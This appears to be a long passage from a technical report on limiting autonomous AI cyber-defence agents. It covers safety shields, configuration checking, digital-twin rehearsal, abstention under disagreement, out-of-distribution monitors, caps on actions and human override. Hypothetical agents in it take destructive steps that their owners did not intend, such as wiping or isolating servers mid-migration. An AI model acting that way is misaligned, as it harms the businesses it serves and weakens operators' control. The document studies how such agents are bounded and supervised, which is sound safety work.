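The shield reaches the opposite answer by working backwards. It first marks the outage in step 2. It then marks the state in step 1 with B isolated, because no action from there can prevent the outage, since the isolation has another step to run and the maintenance is coming. Isolating B now would lead directly to a marked state, so the shield forbids it. The only containment action left is throttling, which does not lead to a marked state. The agent can isolate B from step 3 onwards, when C is back, if no more maintenance is due.

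The shield also permits doing nothing, because that keeps a replica online and the shield enforces only the requirement the owner gave it. Suppose the owner adds a second requirement, that an infected replica must never stay connected. Isolation still causes an outage and throttling now breaks the new requirement, so the starting state is outside the winning region. No shield can satisfy both requirements, so a person has to decide beforehand whether an outage or an active infection is worse.

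This works only if the model includes the maintenance. If the calendar omitted it, the shield would allow the isolation and the service would go down, because a shield's guarantee holds only within its model.

The shield could also do its calculation while the agent is running instead of storing a complete table in advance. Könighofer and colleagues do this by examining only the next *k* steps. In this example, the shield repeats the mistake with *k* = 1 but avoids it with *k* = 2. They recommend looking further ahead than the agent's next decision, but cannot guarantee that the calculation will finish in time. The method therefore suits settings where the agent can safely wait, but not a server that may be losing 50 files a second.

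### What *Shielded Analysis* proves

*Shielded Analysis* (Hsain and Almuhammadi, 2026) is the most direct application of safety games to network defence. It uses the game mainly during network design, to find out whether the network can be defended at all.

Their network has five machines: a gateway, a web server, a workstation, a database and a backup server. Each machine is clean, compromised, detected (compromised and known to be), isolated or destroyed. The attacker starts on the gateway and takes turns with the defender. It can spread to a neighbouring machine or destroy one that it holds, but may choose "destroy" only twice. The defender can inspect, isolate, reconnect or repair one machine per turn. It must meet two requirements:

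- The database and the backup server are never both compromised or destroyed.
- At least three machines stay in operation.

The game has 5<sup>5</sup> × 2 × 6 × 4 = 150,000 states, counting the machines' conditions, whose turn it is, and the bookkeeping for the requirements and the attacker's limit. Of these, 100,000 break a requirement. Working backwards marks another 26,270, leaving a winning region of 23,730 states that includes the starting state. This proves that the defender has a strategy that meets both requirements whatever a permitted attacker does in this game. If the starting state had been marked, no such strategy would exist.

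Hsain and Almuhammadi then changed the network or the rules in four ways, and trained a defender and an attacker against each other inside each winning region. Every version passed the safety test, but the share of machines that stayed clean differed widely:

| Version | Winning states | Average share of clean machines |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 23,730 | 53.9% |
| Many more connections between machines | 23,310 | 22.7% |
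| Attacker may destroy without limit | 20,526 | 47.5% |
| Only two machines need to stay in operation | 33,966 | 77.9% |
| Forgotten VPN shortcut removed | 23,858 | 80.7% |

When the network had many more connections, only about one of its five machines was clean on average, yet the defender never broke a requirement. A proof of safety is therefore weak evidence that the network is doing well, unless the requirements cover everything the owner cares about. Removing the shortcut, a direct connection from the gateway to the workstation, hardly changed the winning region but kept the network much cleaner. This finding is probably more useful to an engineer than the proof.

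The experiments do not use an established cyber defence simulator. Hsain and Almuhammadi discuss the widely used CybORG and its CAGE competitions only as related work. They object that success against particular attackers cannot prove that no attacker would win. That is correct, but their proof applies only to their own game, which is much simpler than a real network. In particular, both players see the complete state, so the shield can use the fact that the workstation is compromised even while the game labels the defender "unaware" of it. A real defence agent is not given this information, and most of its work is detecting such compromises.

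The other obstacle is that the number of states grows rapidly with the number of machines. With the same requirements, ten machines would give about 469 million states and twenty more than four quadrillion. A shield for a company network would have to leave out most of the detail, as the replica example does by keeping only two machines and a calendar. Pranger and Könighofer recommend this kind of simplification but warn that it takes considerable expertise.

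### Checking the effect of a network change

Some consequences are much easier to calculate, such as where traffic would go if an agent's proposed firewall or routing rule took effect. VeriFlow, which Ahmed Khurshid and colleagues presented in 2013, was an early system that did this in real time, with most checks taking less than a millisecond. It intercepts each new rule on its way from the network's central control software to the switches that carry the traffic. It groups packets that the network treats alike, then traces the paths of only the groups that the new rule affects. If some traffic would loop, disappear or reach a forbidden machine, VeriFlow can raise an alarm or block the rule.

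Later tools check whole configurations. Hsain and Almuhammadi cite several, including one from 2017 by Beckett and colleagues. They note that the most general kind covers every possible environment, including any set of routes that neighbouring networks might announce.

This kind of check would close the firewall loophole in the rule about isolating customer-facing servers, because it tests whether customers can still reach the web shop, regardless of the action's name.

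However, the check covers only paths, so it cannot detect whether a reachable server is working. In the replica example, it would confirm that customers can still reach C and approve the isolation of B, unless somebody had also given it data about the maintenance. It also has no opponent in its model, as Hsain and Almuhammadi point out, so it cannot predict whether the attacker's next move will make the new configuration unsafe. It is still one of the more attractive safeguards for a defence agent that edits firewall rules, because it is fast and requires no assumptions about the attacker.

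### Rehearsing a response in a copy

Many responses, such as killing a process or resetting a password, do not change a route, and nobody has equations to predict their effects. An agent can instead try the command in a digital twin, a working copy of the affected system isolated from the real one.

The planner in *Agentic Incident Response through Digital Twin-Enhanced Multiscale Planning* (Gao, Li and Hammar, 2026) predicts the consequences of recovery commands before choosing one. One part simulates how the attack may spread and decides which machine to recover next. A small language model then proposes several commands for that machine and predicts how the rest of the recovery would go after each. The planner runs commands in a digital twin, rules out any that do not work, and picks the one with the shortest expected recovery.

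The tests covered three attacks on a network of five servers, with 50 runs per method for each attack. The planner recovered the system in about 90 per cent of runs. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and two other large models recovered it in less than 75 per cent, even though they were given the planner's order of recovery. A similar planner without checks in the twin succeeded in between 50 and 65 per cent of runs, which is the best evidence that rehearsal helps.

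That evidence is weaker than it looks, because the final tests also ran in the twin. Commands that had worked in rehearsal ran on the same system again, whereas a real server may differ from its copy. The reported recovery times also leave out planning, the language model's computation and the checks in the twin. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that a failed check adds further delay, since the planner has to generate new commands and reset the twin. During a ransomware attack, that delay may matter more than the 15.1 per cent that the planner saved on execution.

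Testing the isolation command on a twin of the application server would also fail to reveal the mistake, because the command would run correctly and the twin has no customers to be affected. The twin is more useful for investigation. An analyst could let the renaming continue there and check whether the files remain readable, which would help distinguish a migration from ransomware without risk to the real server. Readable files would not completely rule out ransomware, because some malware behaves differently when it detects a copy.

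### Abstaining when the candidates disagree

Rehearsing every command takes time, so a planner might do it only when it is unsure. Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2026), in *Hallucination-Resistant Security Planning with a Large Language Model*, use disagreement as the sign of doubt. Their language model proposes *N* candidate actions and predicts for each how many more actions the recovery would need. From these predictions, *T*<sub>1</sub> to *T<sub>N</sub>*, with average *T̄*, the planner calculates a consistency score:

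*λ* = exp( −(*β*/*N*) Σ (*T<sub>i</sub>* − *T̄*)² )

The score is 1 if all the predictions agree and falls towards 0 as they spread out. If the score is above a threshold, the planner picks the action with the shortest predicted recovery time. If not, the planner abstains, gets feedback from a digital twin or an expert, and proposes new actions.

Hammar and colleagues used three candidates, *β* = 0.9 and a threshold of 0.9. With these settings, the planner abstains if one prediction differs from the other two by a single action. For example, predictions of 5, 5 and 6 more actions give a score of about 0.82, which is below the threshold.

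The threshold was chosen using 100 cases in which the planner's preferred action was a hallucination, defined as an action that does not shorten the expected recovery. The method guarantees that the planner will act in at most 5 per cent of such cases, provided that future ones come from the same distribution as the 100. An attacker with a new technique can break that condition. The guarantee also does not limit the proportion of the planner's executed actions that are hallucinations. Suppose the preferred action is a hallucination in 100 of 1,000 decisions. On average, the planner will carry out at most five of those. But if it acts in only 45 of the other 900 decisions, up to one in ten of the actions it takes will be a hallucination.

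In tests on records of 25 incidents, the planner needed 12.02 actions on average to recover, against 16.21 for the best of three large models from 2025. Abstaining cut the rate of hallucinated actions from 6 to 2 per cent. The planner requested feedback 2.24 times on average, and about half of these requests were unnecessary. Hammar and colleagues present the planner as a tool for advising an operator, and the results are encouraging for that use. But they counted actions rather than minutes, so the tests do not show whether the planner would be fast enough to act on its own.

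The candidates can also agree and be wrong. If the language model has misclassified a migration as ransomware, all three candidates may begin by isolating the server and predict five more actions. The score is then 1, indicating full confidence, and the planner goes ahead. The paper defines a hallucination by progress towards recovery, so an action that speeds up recovery but stops the payment system for an hour might not count as one.

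### Noticing unfamiliar conditions

A planner that compares its own answers will miss a mistake that they all share. Another approach, out-of-distribution detection, compares the present situation with those the agent was trained on. If they differ, the agent's record in testing is poor evidence that it will behave well now.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Neurosymbolic Autonomous Cyber Agents* (Samaddar, Potteiger and Koutsoukos, 2024) adds such a monitor to an agent that combines learned parts with a readable decision tree. The paper uses CybORG's CAGE Challenge 2, a simulated company network in which an attacker tries to reach and disrupt a critical server. One attacker, Meander, takes over each part of the network before moving on. Another, B_line, uses knowledge of the network to head straight for the server.

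The monitor works much like a large lookup table. Samaddar and colleagues ran the agent against each attacker for 10,000 rounds of 100 steps and recorded every transition (the state, the agent's action and the next state). While the agent operates, the monitor looks up each new transition. If the transition's probability in the training data is at or below a threshold *ρ*, the monitor reports an unfamiliar situation, and the agent restores the affected machine to an earlier safe state.

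The choice of threshold made an enormous difference. In 1,000 new rounds against each attacker, using the same attackers as in training, the monitor flagged this many:

| Threshold *ρ* | Meander | B_line |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (never seen in training) | 15 | 1 |
| 0.00001 | 1,000 | 782 |
| 0.0001 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Nothing about these attackers was new, so the flags were probably false alarms. Even a threshold of one in 100,000 made the monitor useless, because a round has 100 steps and one rare step is enough to flag the whole round. Samaddar and colleagues therefore set *ρ* to zero, so that the monitor flags only transitions that never appeared in training. How often it does so depends on the length of the training recordings.

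With that setting, it worked well when the attacker changed its behaviour. When Meander switched to B_line in the middle of a round, the monitor flagged the change at the next step. The agent restored the machine, changed to the policy it had learned for B_line, and encountered at most two unfamiliar transitions per round. If the agent changed policy without restoring the machine, the unfamiliar transitions continued. They also continued when Samaddar and colleagues removed the policy for B_line, so that the attacker was unknown to the agent. The monitor still detected the switch, but the agent had no suitable policy to change to.

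Samaddar and colleagues point out that all this happened in a simulator. On a real network, the choice of fallback would cause trouble. They argue that an agent should hand situations it cannot handle to experts, yet their agent responds by restoring a machine, which on a real server can mean wiping it and reloading an old copy. The agent does this when a situation differs from its training, which is a poor sign of whether an attack is under way. The first time the application server went through a migration, the agent would restore it and undo hours of approved work, but it would not flag ransomware it had seen in training.

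Researchers have since looked for better fallbacks, mostly for robots. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes FORTRESS, which uses large AI models to devise a fallback for a mobile robot in real time. FORTRESS treats a fallback as safe if it is not close to a known failure. This test is risky for a network because attackers look for failures that nobody has recorded. The same survey describes a design closer to Simplex, in which a program continually calculates the states that a learned controller could soon reach and switches to a safety controller if any is unsafe. For cyber defence, *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) still lists combining adaptive detection with formal safety constraints as an open problem.

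Until someone solves this problem, the agent should respond mildly to unfamiliar situations. An owner could limit the agent to giving advice, as Kang and colleagues do when information about planned changes is missing, but advice will not stop new ransomware. For the application server, pausing the renaming process and calling an analyst would be a better default than restoring the server or only giving advice, because a migration can probably resume after the call, while encrypted files cannot be recovered without a backup or the key.

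## Limiting the damage of a wrong action

A defence agent will sometimes isolate the wrong server even when its rules, shield and planner all work as designed. The owner can still limit the harm from each mistake.

Ligo, Kott and Linkov (2021) describe the trade-off behind such limits in *Autonomous Cyber Defense Introduces Risk*. Manual defence may be too slow to stop an attack, but automatic defence can itself cause harm, either functional, such as stopping a service, or to people's safety. Kott later compared the agent to "a robot that, by necessity, must be given a chain saw". He wants users to weigh the risk of harm against the losses they would suffer if the agent did nothing, though he admits this is not a fully comforting answer.

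The losses from doing nothing can be large. Lohn and colleagues give the example of HermeticWiper, malware that makes computers unusable by deleting software they need to start up. Russia launched it against Ukraine on the evening before its February 2022 invasion. Engineers analysed it and published detection signatures within hours, but for some victims the response came too late or never came, and the malware was still disabling Ukrainian computers at least a month later.

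Limiting the damage of a wrong action also lets the agent act sooner. In the earlier example, a wrong isolation cost £50,000 and waiting during a real attack cost £200,000, so isolating the server at once was cheaper when the chance of ransomware was above 20 per cent. If a quicker way to reconnect the server cut the cost of a wrong isolation to £10,000, the threshold would fall to 10/(10 + 200), or about 5 per cent.

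### Four bounds

Owners can limit damage in four ways, which are easy to confuse:

| Bound | What the owner limits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reversibility | What stays lost after someone undoes the action | The agent may quarantine a file but not delete it |
| Duration | How long the action lasts if nobody intervenes | A block ends after 30 minutes |
| Blast radius | How many systems, users or services one action can affect | Each order isolates one laptop, never a department |
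| Rate | How many actions the agent may take in a given time | Five isolations in ten minutes |

Suppose the agent wrongly blocks the address of the company's bank. An engineer can reverse the block, but if nobody notices the mistake until Monday, payments fail all weekend. Only a limit on the block's duration would have prevented that. A rate limit would not have helped, because the agent acted only once. The blast radius is the whole company, although the agent blocked just one address.

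The last three bounds combine into a simple ceiling. If the agent takes at most *R* actions an hour, goes wrong for *T* hours before someone stops it, and each action puts at most *B* systems offline for at most *D* hours, then

total outage ≤ *R* × *T* × *B* × *D*

Suppose an automated defence can take at most 30 actions an hour, can act wrongly for at most half an hour, and can take at most two systems offline per action, each for at most an hour. The most downtime it can cause is 30 × 0.5 × 2 × 1 = 30 system-hours. If any of the four numbers has no limit, the total has no limit. The formula counts only time offline, so it omits anything that remains lost after the systems come back.

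### What undoing an action restores

*Assume autonomy*, a Computer Weekly opinion article on security at machine speed, lists reversibility as one of four conditions for trusting automatic defence, along with context, constraint and transparency. It argues that every decision carries disproportionate risk without a quick way to roll back changes. That is true, but "reversible" can be misleading, because undoing an action only restores a setting, such as a network connection, and the owner usually cares more about what happened while the setting was wrong.

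| Action | What an engineer can restore | What stays lost |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate a payment server | The connection | Sales to customers who went elsewhere |
| Isolate a server that relays hospital alarms | The connection | An alert that no nurse received in time |
| Stop a process | The program | Unsaved work and anything held in memory |
| Delete an encryption key | Nothing, unless a copy exists | All the data encrypted with that key |

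A technician can reconnect a hospital server as quickly as a receptionist's laptop, but reconnecting the server does not undo the harm to a patient whose heart stopped during the few minutes it was offline.

Even stopping a process, one of the milder responses on the usual list, can destroy valuable data. In 2017 the researcher Adrien Guinet found that some computers infected with WannaCry still held in memory the numbers needed to rebuild the decryption key. His method worked only if nobody had rebooted the computer and other programs had not overwritten that memory. An agent that rebooted every infected machine would have erased those numbers. This is another reason to pause a suspicious process before stopping it, although pausing can fail in the ways described earlier.

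Designers can often replace an irreversible action with one that contains the attack almost as well. Quarantining a file stops it from running, as deletion would, and suspending an account locks out an intruder just as well as deleting it. Where deletion is unavoidable, a delay allows time to cancel it. Amazon's key management service waits at least seven days after a customer's request before it deletes a key. During that time the key is unusable, but anyone with the right permission can cancel the deletion.

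According to CyberMaterial's *Turing Institute Urges Limits on AI Risks*, the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for artificial intelligence, has urged the government to set "red lines" against generative AI in situations where it could take irreversible action without direct human oversight. It says these tools are unreliable and prone to error, and that people tend to trust their output too much. The recommendation covers national security in general. The institute also calls for recording what autonomous agents do.

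The red line would forbid too much if applied literally to cyber defence, because isolating almost any working server causes some permanent loss, even if only a few minutes of orders. It would also fail to account for the irreversible effects of waiting, since files that ransomware encrypts may be unrecoverable. The rule makes more sense if it covers actions whose main effect nobody can undo, such as wiping a disk or deleting backups. Owners would lose little by accepting this version, because quarantine and suspension are usually available instead. The rule should also protect a few targets, such as the hospital alarm server, because of the harm an outage could cause.

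Reversibility also depends on whether the undo works in practice. A technician may not know which of several hundred rules the agent added, or the agent's action may have cut off the technician's access to the machine. The agent should therefore save each setting before changing it, and Kang and colleagues also want owners to rehearse the rollback. For the application server, someone must reconnect the network and find out which files the migration had moved when the connection dropped.

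### Blocks that expire

An expiry time protects the owner from a mistake that nobody notices. Someone has to discover a wrong block before rolling it back, but a block with a 30-minute limit ends on its own. Yazdinejad and colleagues propose an autonomy envelope that includes such a limit, which only a person can renew.

The timer needs to run outside the agent. If the agent has to remove its own blocks, they stay in place when it crashes or when an engineer shuts it down for misbehaving. A firewall can run the timer itself. An isolated laptop can do the same with a small program that restores the connection after a set time, though malware with administrator rights might restore it early.

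Renewals also need a limit, because an agent that still classifies the bank's address as hostile will block it again as soon as the first block ends. The owner can let the agent renew a block once and require a person to approve any further renewal, or require new evidence for each renewal.

Expiry also ends correct actions. If ransomware is still running on a server when the isolation ends, the malware can reach the network again, and an attacker who knows the time limit can wait for it to pass. Expiry therefore suits actions that are useful only briefly, such as blocking an address that the attacker will soon abandon. For an infected server, it is safer to call a person well before the time runs out and to reconnect the server in stages, first to the backup system and later to everything else.

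### Counting what one action affects

Kott's agent may take destructive actions, such as deleting or quarantining software, only on the computer it runs on. This suits his main example, an agent inside a vehicle or robot. An agent that defends a whole company has to act on many machines, so its owner must count what each order affects.

Many management tools accept a group as a target, so a single command can isolate all 200 laptops in a sales department. The enforcement point should therefore expand the group into its members and count 200 isolations rather than one command. It should also check the result afterwards, since Millstone and colleagues found simulated software that applied a broader filter than their proxy had approved.

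If 40 services look up their settings on one server, isolating that server may cause all 40 to fail, so counting actions or isolated machines can understate the damage. The owner can record such dependencies as a graph, in which an arrow from one system to another means that the first needs the second. The blast radius of an isolation is the isolated machine plus every system that depends on it, directly or through others. For example, if the website needs the application server and the application server needs the database, isolating the database affects all three.

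Dependency records are usually incomplete because people add connections without telling anyone. An owner can supplement them with traffic records that show which machines have communicated with the server in the past month. These records would still miss a program that runs once a year, such as one that prepares the annual accounts.

Several agents can also together exceed a limit that each one stays within. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* describes a proposal by Oesch and colleagues to divide defence among agents that each do one narrow job, which reduces the number of actions available to each. This is sensible, but ten agents that may each isolate five computers can isolate fifty in total, so the enforcement point needs a shared counter for the isolations made by all of them.

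### Five isolations in ten minutes

Suppose an owner sets these limits for a company's computers. The agent may isolate at most five hosts (computers on the network) in each fixed ten-minute window. If it goes wrong, the SOC halts it after 30 minutes, and the team then needs another 20 minutes to reconnect everything. In the worst case the agent uses its full allowance at the start of each window:

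| Isolated at | Hosts | Reconnected at | Host-minutes offline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 minutes | 5 | 50 minutes | 5 × 50 = 250 |
| 10 minutes | 5 | 50 minutes | 5 × 40 = 200 |
| 20 minutes | 5 | 50 minutes | 5 × 30 = 150 |
| **Total** | **15** | | **600** |

The owner can therefore promise the business that an error of this kind will affect at most 15 hosts and cause at most 600 host-minutes of isolation, however badly the agent chooses. If each isolation also expired after 15 minutes, with any renewal counting as a new isolation, the maximum would fall to 15 × 15 = 225 host-minutes.

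The promise depends on when the windows start. The table's figures are for a first window that opens when the error begins. If the windows instead start at fixed clock times and the error begins nine minutes into one of them, the agent can isolate five hosts immediately, five more a minute later, and five at the start of each of the next two windows. That makes 20 hosts and 835 host-minutes before the team has reconnected everything. A sliding window, which allows at most five isolations in any ten minutes, keeps the total at 15 hosts.

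The halt also has to work. CIR Magazine reports that the NCSC told organisations in 2026 to keep an emergency shutdown so that they can "pull the plug" on an agent that behaves unexpectedly. A shutdown stops new isolations but doesn't reconnect hosts that are already offline, so the calculation should include the 20 minutes of restoration.

The same cap also limits the agent when its actions are correct. An unchecked infection that starts on one host and doubles every five minutes reaches 2<sup>6</sup> = 64 hosts in 30 minutes, while the agent is allowed to isolate only 15 in that time. Whether the cap causes the defender to lose the network depends mostly on how early the agent starts.

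Suppose *n* hosts are infected when the agent first acts, it can isolate *c* hosts per window, and the infection grows *g*-fold between windows. After the first round *n* − *c* infected hosts remain, and they grow to *g*(*n* − *c*) by the next. The infection shrinks only if this is less than *n*, which means

*n* < *cg* / (*g* − 1)

An infection that doubles every five minutes quadruples in ten, so an agent that can isolate at most five hosts every ten minutes can contain it only if it starts with fewer than 20/3, or about 6.7, infected hosts. If the agent starts with six, it isolates five, and the one left becomes four ten minutes later, all of which it isolates. If it starts with seven, it leaves two, which become eight. It then leaves three, which become twelve, and it never catches up. An infection that begins on one host reaches seven after about 14 minutes.

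Raising the cap to 25 isolations per window gains the owner only 11 minutes. The agent can then defeat an infection of up to 33 hosts, which gives it until about 25 minutes after the infection starts. But a misbehaving agent could also isolate 75 hosts and cause 3,000 host-minutes of outage. Detecting the infection 11 minutes earlier would be just as useful, without that risk.

All this assumes that the agent knows which hosts are infected, which it may not. An attacker who knows about the cap can also use it up. The attacker might gain ten minutes by triggering alarms on five unimportant laptops before starting the real attack on a server. The owner can prevent this by reserving part of the cap for important machines, or by letting the agent reconnect a laptop early to make room for a server.

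### Caps that vary with the evidence

A fixed cap is the same for a doubtful alarm as for a confirmed outbreak. One alternative is to raise the cap as the evidence gets stronger. The agent might be allowed to isolate one host in ten minutes if a single detector raises an alarm, five if a second sensor detects the same threat, and 25 once a person declares an outbreak.

The agent's record can count as evidence too. Computer Weekly advises organisations to keep automatic actions tightly scoped and to widen them gradually "as confidence is earned". *Earned Autonomy* turns this idea into a framework in which an agent must show that it deserves authority before it gets any. According to the paper, operators currently either accept a vendor's accuracy claims without evidence from their own network or approve whole classes of action in advance. The paper argues that neither method justifies automatic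 action against a new, fast attack that fits no existing playbook.

A good track record does not fully justify raising an agent's cap, because the agent earns that record mostly on common incidents, such as infected laptops, and the owner needs the higher cap for rare ones. Fifty correct laptop isolations are good evidence about the next laptop but much weaker evidence about an outbreak on the servers, where the symptoms and the harm from an error both differ. Lohn and colleagues recommend that policymakers match the trustworthiness they require of an agent to the risk of the decisions it may make, so it seems right to keep separate records and caps for laptops and servers.

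The number of alarms is the most dangerous kind of evidence for raising the cap on the agent's actions. Fifty hosts may raise the same alarm within a minute because of a fast outbreak or a faulty update to the detector, and a cap that rises with the count would let the agent do more in either case. If a company has such a fault once a year and a real outbreak of this size once every five years, five out of six bursts will be faults. The cap should rise only on evidence that the same fault could not have produced, such as a file that a separate program has tried and failed to open.

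An owner could also lower the cap and have the agent request human help when alarms surge but no independent sensor confirms them. This would delay the response to some real outbreaks. It would be reasonable for a staffed SOC, but a poor choice for a company that faces attacks that spread within minutes and has no analysts on duty at night.

### Mistakes by working security products

In April 2025 a burst of false alarms from a Microsoft service locked many users out of their accounts. Microsoft had found that its internal logs were storing some users' refresh tokens, the credentials that keep people signed in, and cancelled the tokens as a precaution. According to its notice to customers, the cancellation inadvertently triggered alerts in Entra, its account management service, warning that the users' credentials might have leaked. The alerts went out over five hours on 20 April. Where an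 organisation had set Entra to block high-risk users automatically, people lost access to their accounts. Microsoft said it had no indication that anyone had gained unauthorised access to the tokens.

Each block affected one person, and an administrator could reverse it by marking the user as safe. These safeguards were not enough because so many blocks came at once. A limit of 20 automatic blocks an hour would have kept the damage in any one organisation to roughly 100 accounts.

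An error in Microsoft Defender in January 2023 was hard to undo. After a faulty update, a rule meant to stop malicious Office macros matched harmless files, and Defender deleted shortcuts from users' Start menus and taskbars. The programs were intact, but many people could not find them. Microsoft's corrected update stopped the deletions but did not restore the shortcuts, so the company also published a script to recreate some of them. If Defender had quarantined the shortcuts instead of deleting them, restoring them would have been much simpler.

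But quarantine can fail as well, because it can cut off the usual way of restoring a file. In April 2010 an update to McAfee's antivirus software mistook svchost.exe, an essential part of Windows, for a virus. The software quarantined the file on many computers running Windows XP, which then lost their network connection or restarted repeatedly. McAfee soon issued a corrected update, but computers without a network connection could not download it, so technicians had to repair machines by hand even though the file was still safe in quarantine.

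A faulty update, not automatic containment, caused the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, which is often mentioned alongside such cases. The update changed the data that CrowdStrike's security software uses to detect attacks. It made the software try to read memory that it should not have, which crashed Windows. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then it had crashed about 8.5 million computers, by Microsoft's estimate. A cap on isolations would have made no difference, because the agent took no action. The remedy was to release updates in stages, which CrowdStrike afterwards promised to do. Owners of defence agents need the same protection, because a new detection rule or model that reaches every machine at once can make them all fail together.

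### How Microsoft and Darktrace bound their products

Microsoft sells a feature called automatic attack disruption, which combines signals from email, accounts and computers and acts when they indicate with high confidence that an attack is under way. It can disable a user's account or contain a device. When a device is contained, other computers running Defender block communication with it. This works even if the device doesn't run Defender itself.

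Customers can exclude particular users and devices from these automatic responses, and analysts can undo an action from a central list. For critical machines, such as the servers that handle logins, Microsoft's documentation describes a form of containment that blocks only certain kinds of traffic. This limits the disruption a wrong action can cause without leaving the machine unprotected.

Microsoft says the feature disrupts ransomware attacks in three minutes on average. A buyer would also need to know how often the feature contains a healthy device.

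Darktrace, a British security company, relies more on mild and temporary actions. Its software learns how each device normally behaves. When a device does something unusual, the software can block one type of connection, restrict the device to its normal behaviour, or, in serious cases, quarantine it. Each action lasts for a set period, which an operator can extend or cut short. Customers can also require human confirmation before the software acts. Darktrace's *Managing AI Decision-Making in Cyber Security* advertises a framework for deciding when to override such a system and what records to keep, but it too is a vendor's account of its own field.

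Restricting a device to its normal behaviour is an attractive compromise because most of its users notice nothing. It would work less well on the application server. The software might block a migration to a new storage system, because the migration creates connections that the server has never made before. The restriction also might not stop ransomware from encrypting files on the server's own disk, which may need no unusual connection. It would still make it harder for the malware to spread or send out stolen data.

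The application team could avoid the first problem by excluding the server from automatic responses on the evening of the migration. But people forget to remove exclusions, and an attacker who finds one can use the server without triggering an automatic response. The exclusion should therefore have an expiry time, as a block does, set to the end of the migration window.

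## Human intervention when actions take seconds

In the example of the cap on isolations, the damage stayed within its limit only because the SOC halted the faulty agent after 30 minutes. Many owners want closer control, with a person either approving each action or watching the agent and stepping in before it does harm. Both take time, but an agent can isolate a server in a second or two.

### Three forms of human control

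People can control a defence agent in three ways:

- Approval before an action. The agent proposes isolating the server, and nothing happens until a person agrees.
- Supervision with power to stop. The agent isolates the server by itself while a person watches and can interrupt or reverse what it does.
- Authority granted in advance. A person approves a class of actions once, such as isolating any laptop with confirmed ransomware, and the agent carries them out without asking again.

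The NCSC's interim advice of August 2026, which Turner summarises, calls approval "human-in-the-loop" and supervision "human-on-the-loop". An agent that runs without human review is "human-out-of-the-loop". Supervision also depends on authority granted in advance, because the agent acts before the supervisor decides.

### How long people take

A randomised trial at Microsoft gives a rough idea of how quickly a trained analyst can judge an alert. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025), 167 professional analysts each classified 25 emails that users had reported as suspicious. The published table labels its times as seconds, but they only add up as minutes. For analysts helped by an AI agent, five malicious emails at 2.8 and 20 harmless ones at 1.8 come to 50, close to the 50.5 in the table's last column. An analyst with the evidence already on screen therefore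 seems to need about two minutes per email. The language models in PocketAgents took between 26 and 76 seconds to investigate and block an attack.

Suppose ransomware encrypts 50 files a second and the agent needs approval to isolate the server:

| Who must approve | Time to notice and log in | Time to decide | Files lost while waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst on shift | 1 minute | 2 minutes | 9,000 |
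| Engineer on call at night | 10 minutes | 2 minutes | 36,000 |

Only the two-minute figure comes from the trial, and judging a server may take longer than judging an email. Even so, approval would be by far the slowest step in the response.

A supervisor who needs three minutes to respond can't stop an isolation that takes effect in two seconds, but can end it after three minutes, which helps a good deal if the outage would otherwise last an hour. Supervision therefore works for actions whose harm builds up over time, such as a wrong isolation or a long series of blocks, but not for an action that does all its harm at once, such as deleting the only backup. An owner could make the agent announce each isolation and wait 30 seconds for a veto, but this ransomware would encrypt 1,500 files in that time, and the supervisor would still need another two and a half minutes.

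When an action takes seconds, a person can decide on it beforehand only if they do so before the particular case arises. They can take as long as they like, but they have to decide without knowing the details of the case. In Kang and colleagues' Scenario A, for example, the declared limits left out the migration.

### When approval is worth the wait

The obvious reply is that many responses aren't urgent, and that the gravest ones are often the least urgent. Approval is worth the delay if

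(1 − *p*) × *c* × *q* > *p* × *w* × *t*

where *p* is the chance that the attack is real, *c* is the cost of a wrong action, *q* is the share of wrong actions that the reviewer catches, *w* is the loss per minute of waiting during a real attack, and *t* is the delay in minutes. The formula leaves out correct actions that the reviewer wrongly refuses.

Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that a server has ransomware, and a human reviewer catches half of all wrong actions. Isolating the server wrongly costs £50,000, and waiting during an attack costs £20,000 a minute. On average, a three-minute approval saves £12,500 (0.5 × £50,000 × 0.5) but costs £30,000 (0.5 × £20,000 × 3), so the agent should isolate the server without waiting for approval.

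Wiping the server, however, might destroy £500,000 worth of work if it is in the middle of a migration. Waiting costs much less once the server is off the network, say £500 a minute. An hour's delay for approval then saves £125,000 on average and costs £15,000.

The reply is therefore right about wiping disks, deleting backups and resetting every password in the company. It also suggests a sensible division of labour, in which the agent takes a quick, reversible step under authority granted in advance and a person decides on the drastic step that follows. This works less well where the quick step would itself have serious consequences, as it would for the hospital alarm server.

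### SecODD's four control states

Kang and colleagues build these forms of control into SecODD as four states. The agent is always in one of them:

1. **Advisory.** The agent proposes an action and a person ratifies it.
2. **Reversible automatic.** The agent acts by itself, provided that rollback can finish within a set time. Quarantining one computer is an example.
3. **High-impact automatic.** The agent takes a serious action that someone has authorised in advance, such as freezing an application's account on a critical system. A person must review the action afterwards.
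4. **Halt.** The agent stops work and keeps only the authority that carries the least risk.

Alarms, human overrides and failed checks on software updates can move the agent between states. For example, the start of a migration could move the agent that guards the application server from the reversible automatic state to the advisory state.

The high-impact state is the hardest to justify, because a review afterwards can't prevent anything. Kang and colleagues partly address this by requiring two people to approve high-impact actions that affect identity systems, customer-facing systems or policies shared between organisations. But an action that two people must approve first is no longer automatic, so the framework would be clearer if it listed these actions under the advisory state.

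### The probability of a timely override

SecODD also measures whether human control is real. The intervention probability is

*P*<sub>int</sub>(*s*, *t*) = Pr[ qualified override within *τ*<sub>O</sub> | *s*, *t* ]

It is the chance that a qualified person overrides the agent within a set time *τ*<sub>O</sub>, given the control state *s* and the moment *t*. An owner can estimate it from records of how fast people acknowledged past alerts, whether the override channel was working, and who was on call.

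Drills provide another estimate of the probability of a timely override. If a company runs 200 drills and 120 end in a timely override, the estimate is 120/200 = 0.6. But the probability may differ between day and night. Suppose 90 of 100 drills succeeded in office hours and 30 of 100 succeeded at night. The estimate is then 0.9 by day and 0.3 by night, and attackers can choose to strike at night. Turner reports similar reasoning from the NCSC, which suggests starting experiments in office hours and extending them to nights and weekends once the controls have proved effective.

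The probability feeds into an accountability score for each action:

*L* = *α* × [outside the limits] + *β* × (1 − *P*<sub>int</sub>) + *γ* × [due care failed]

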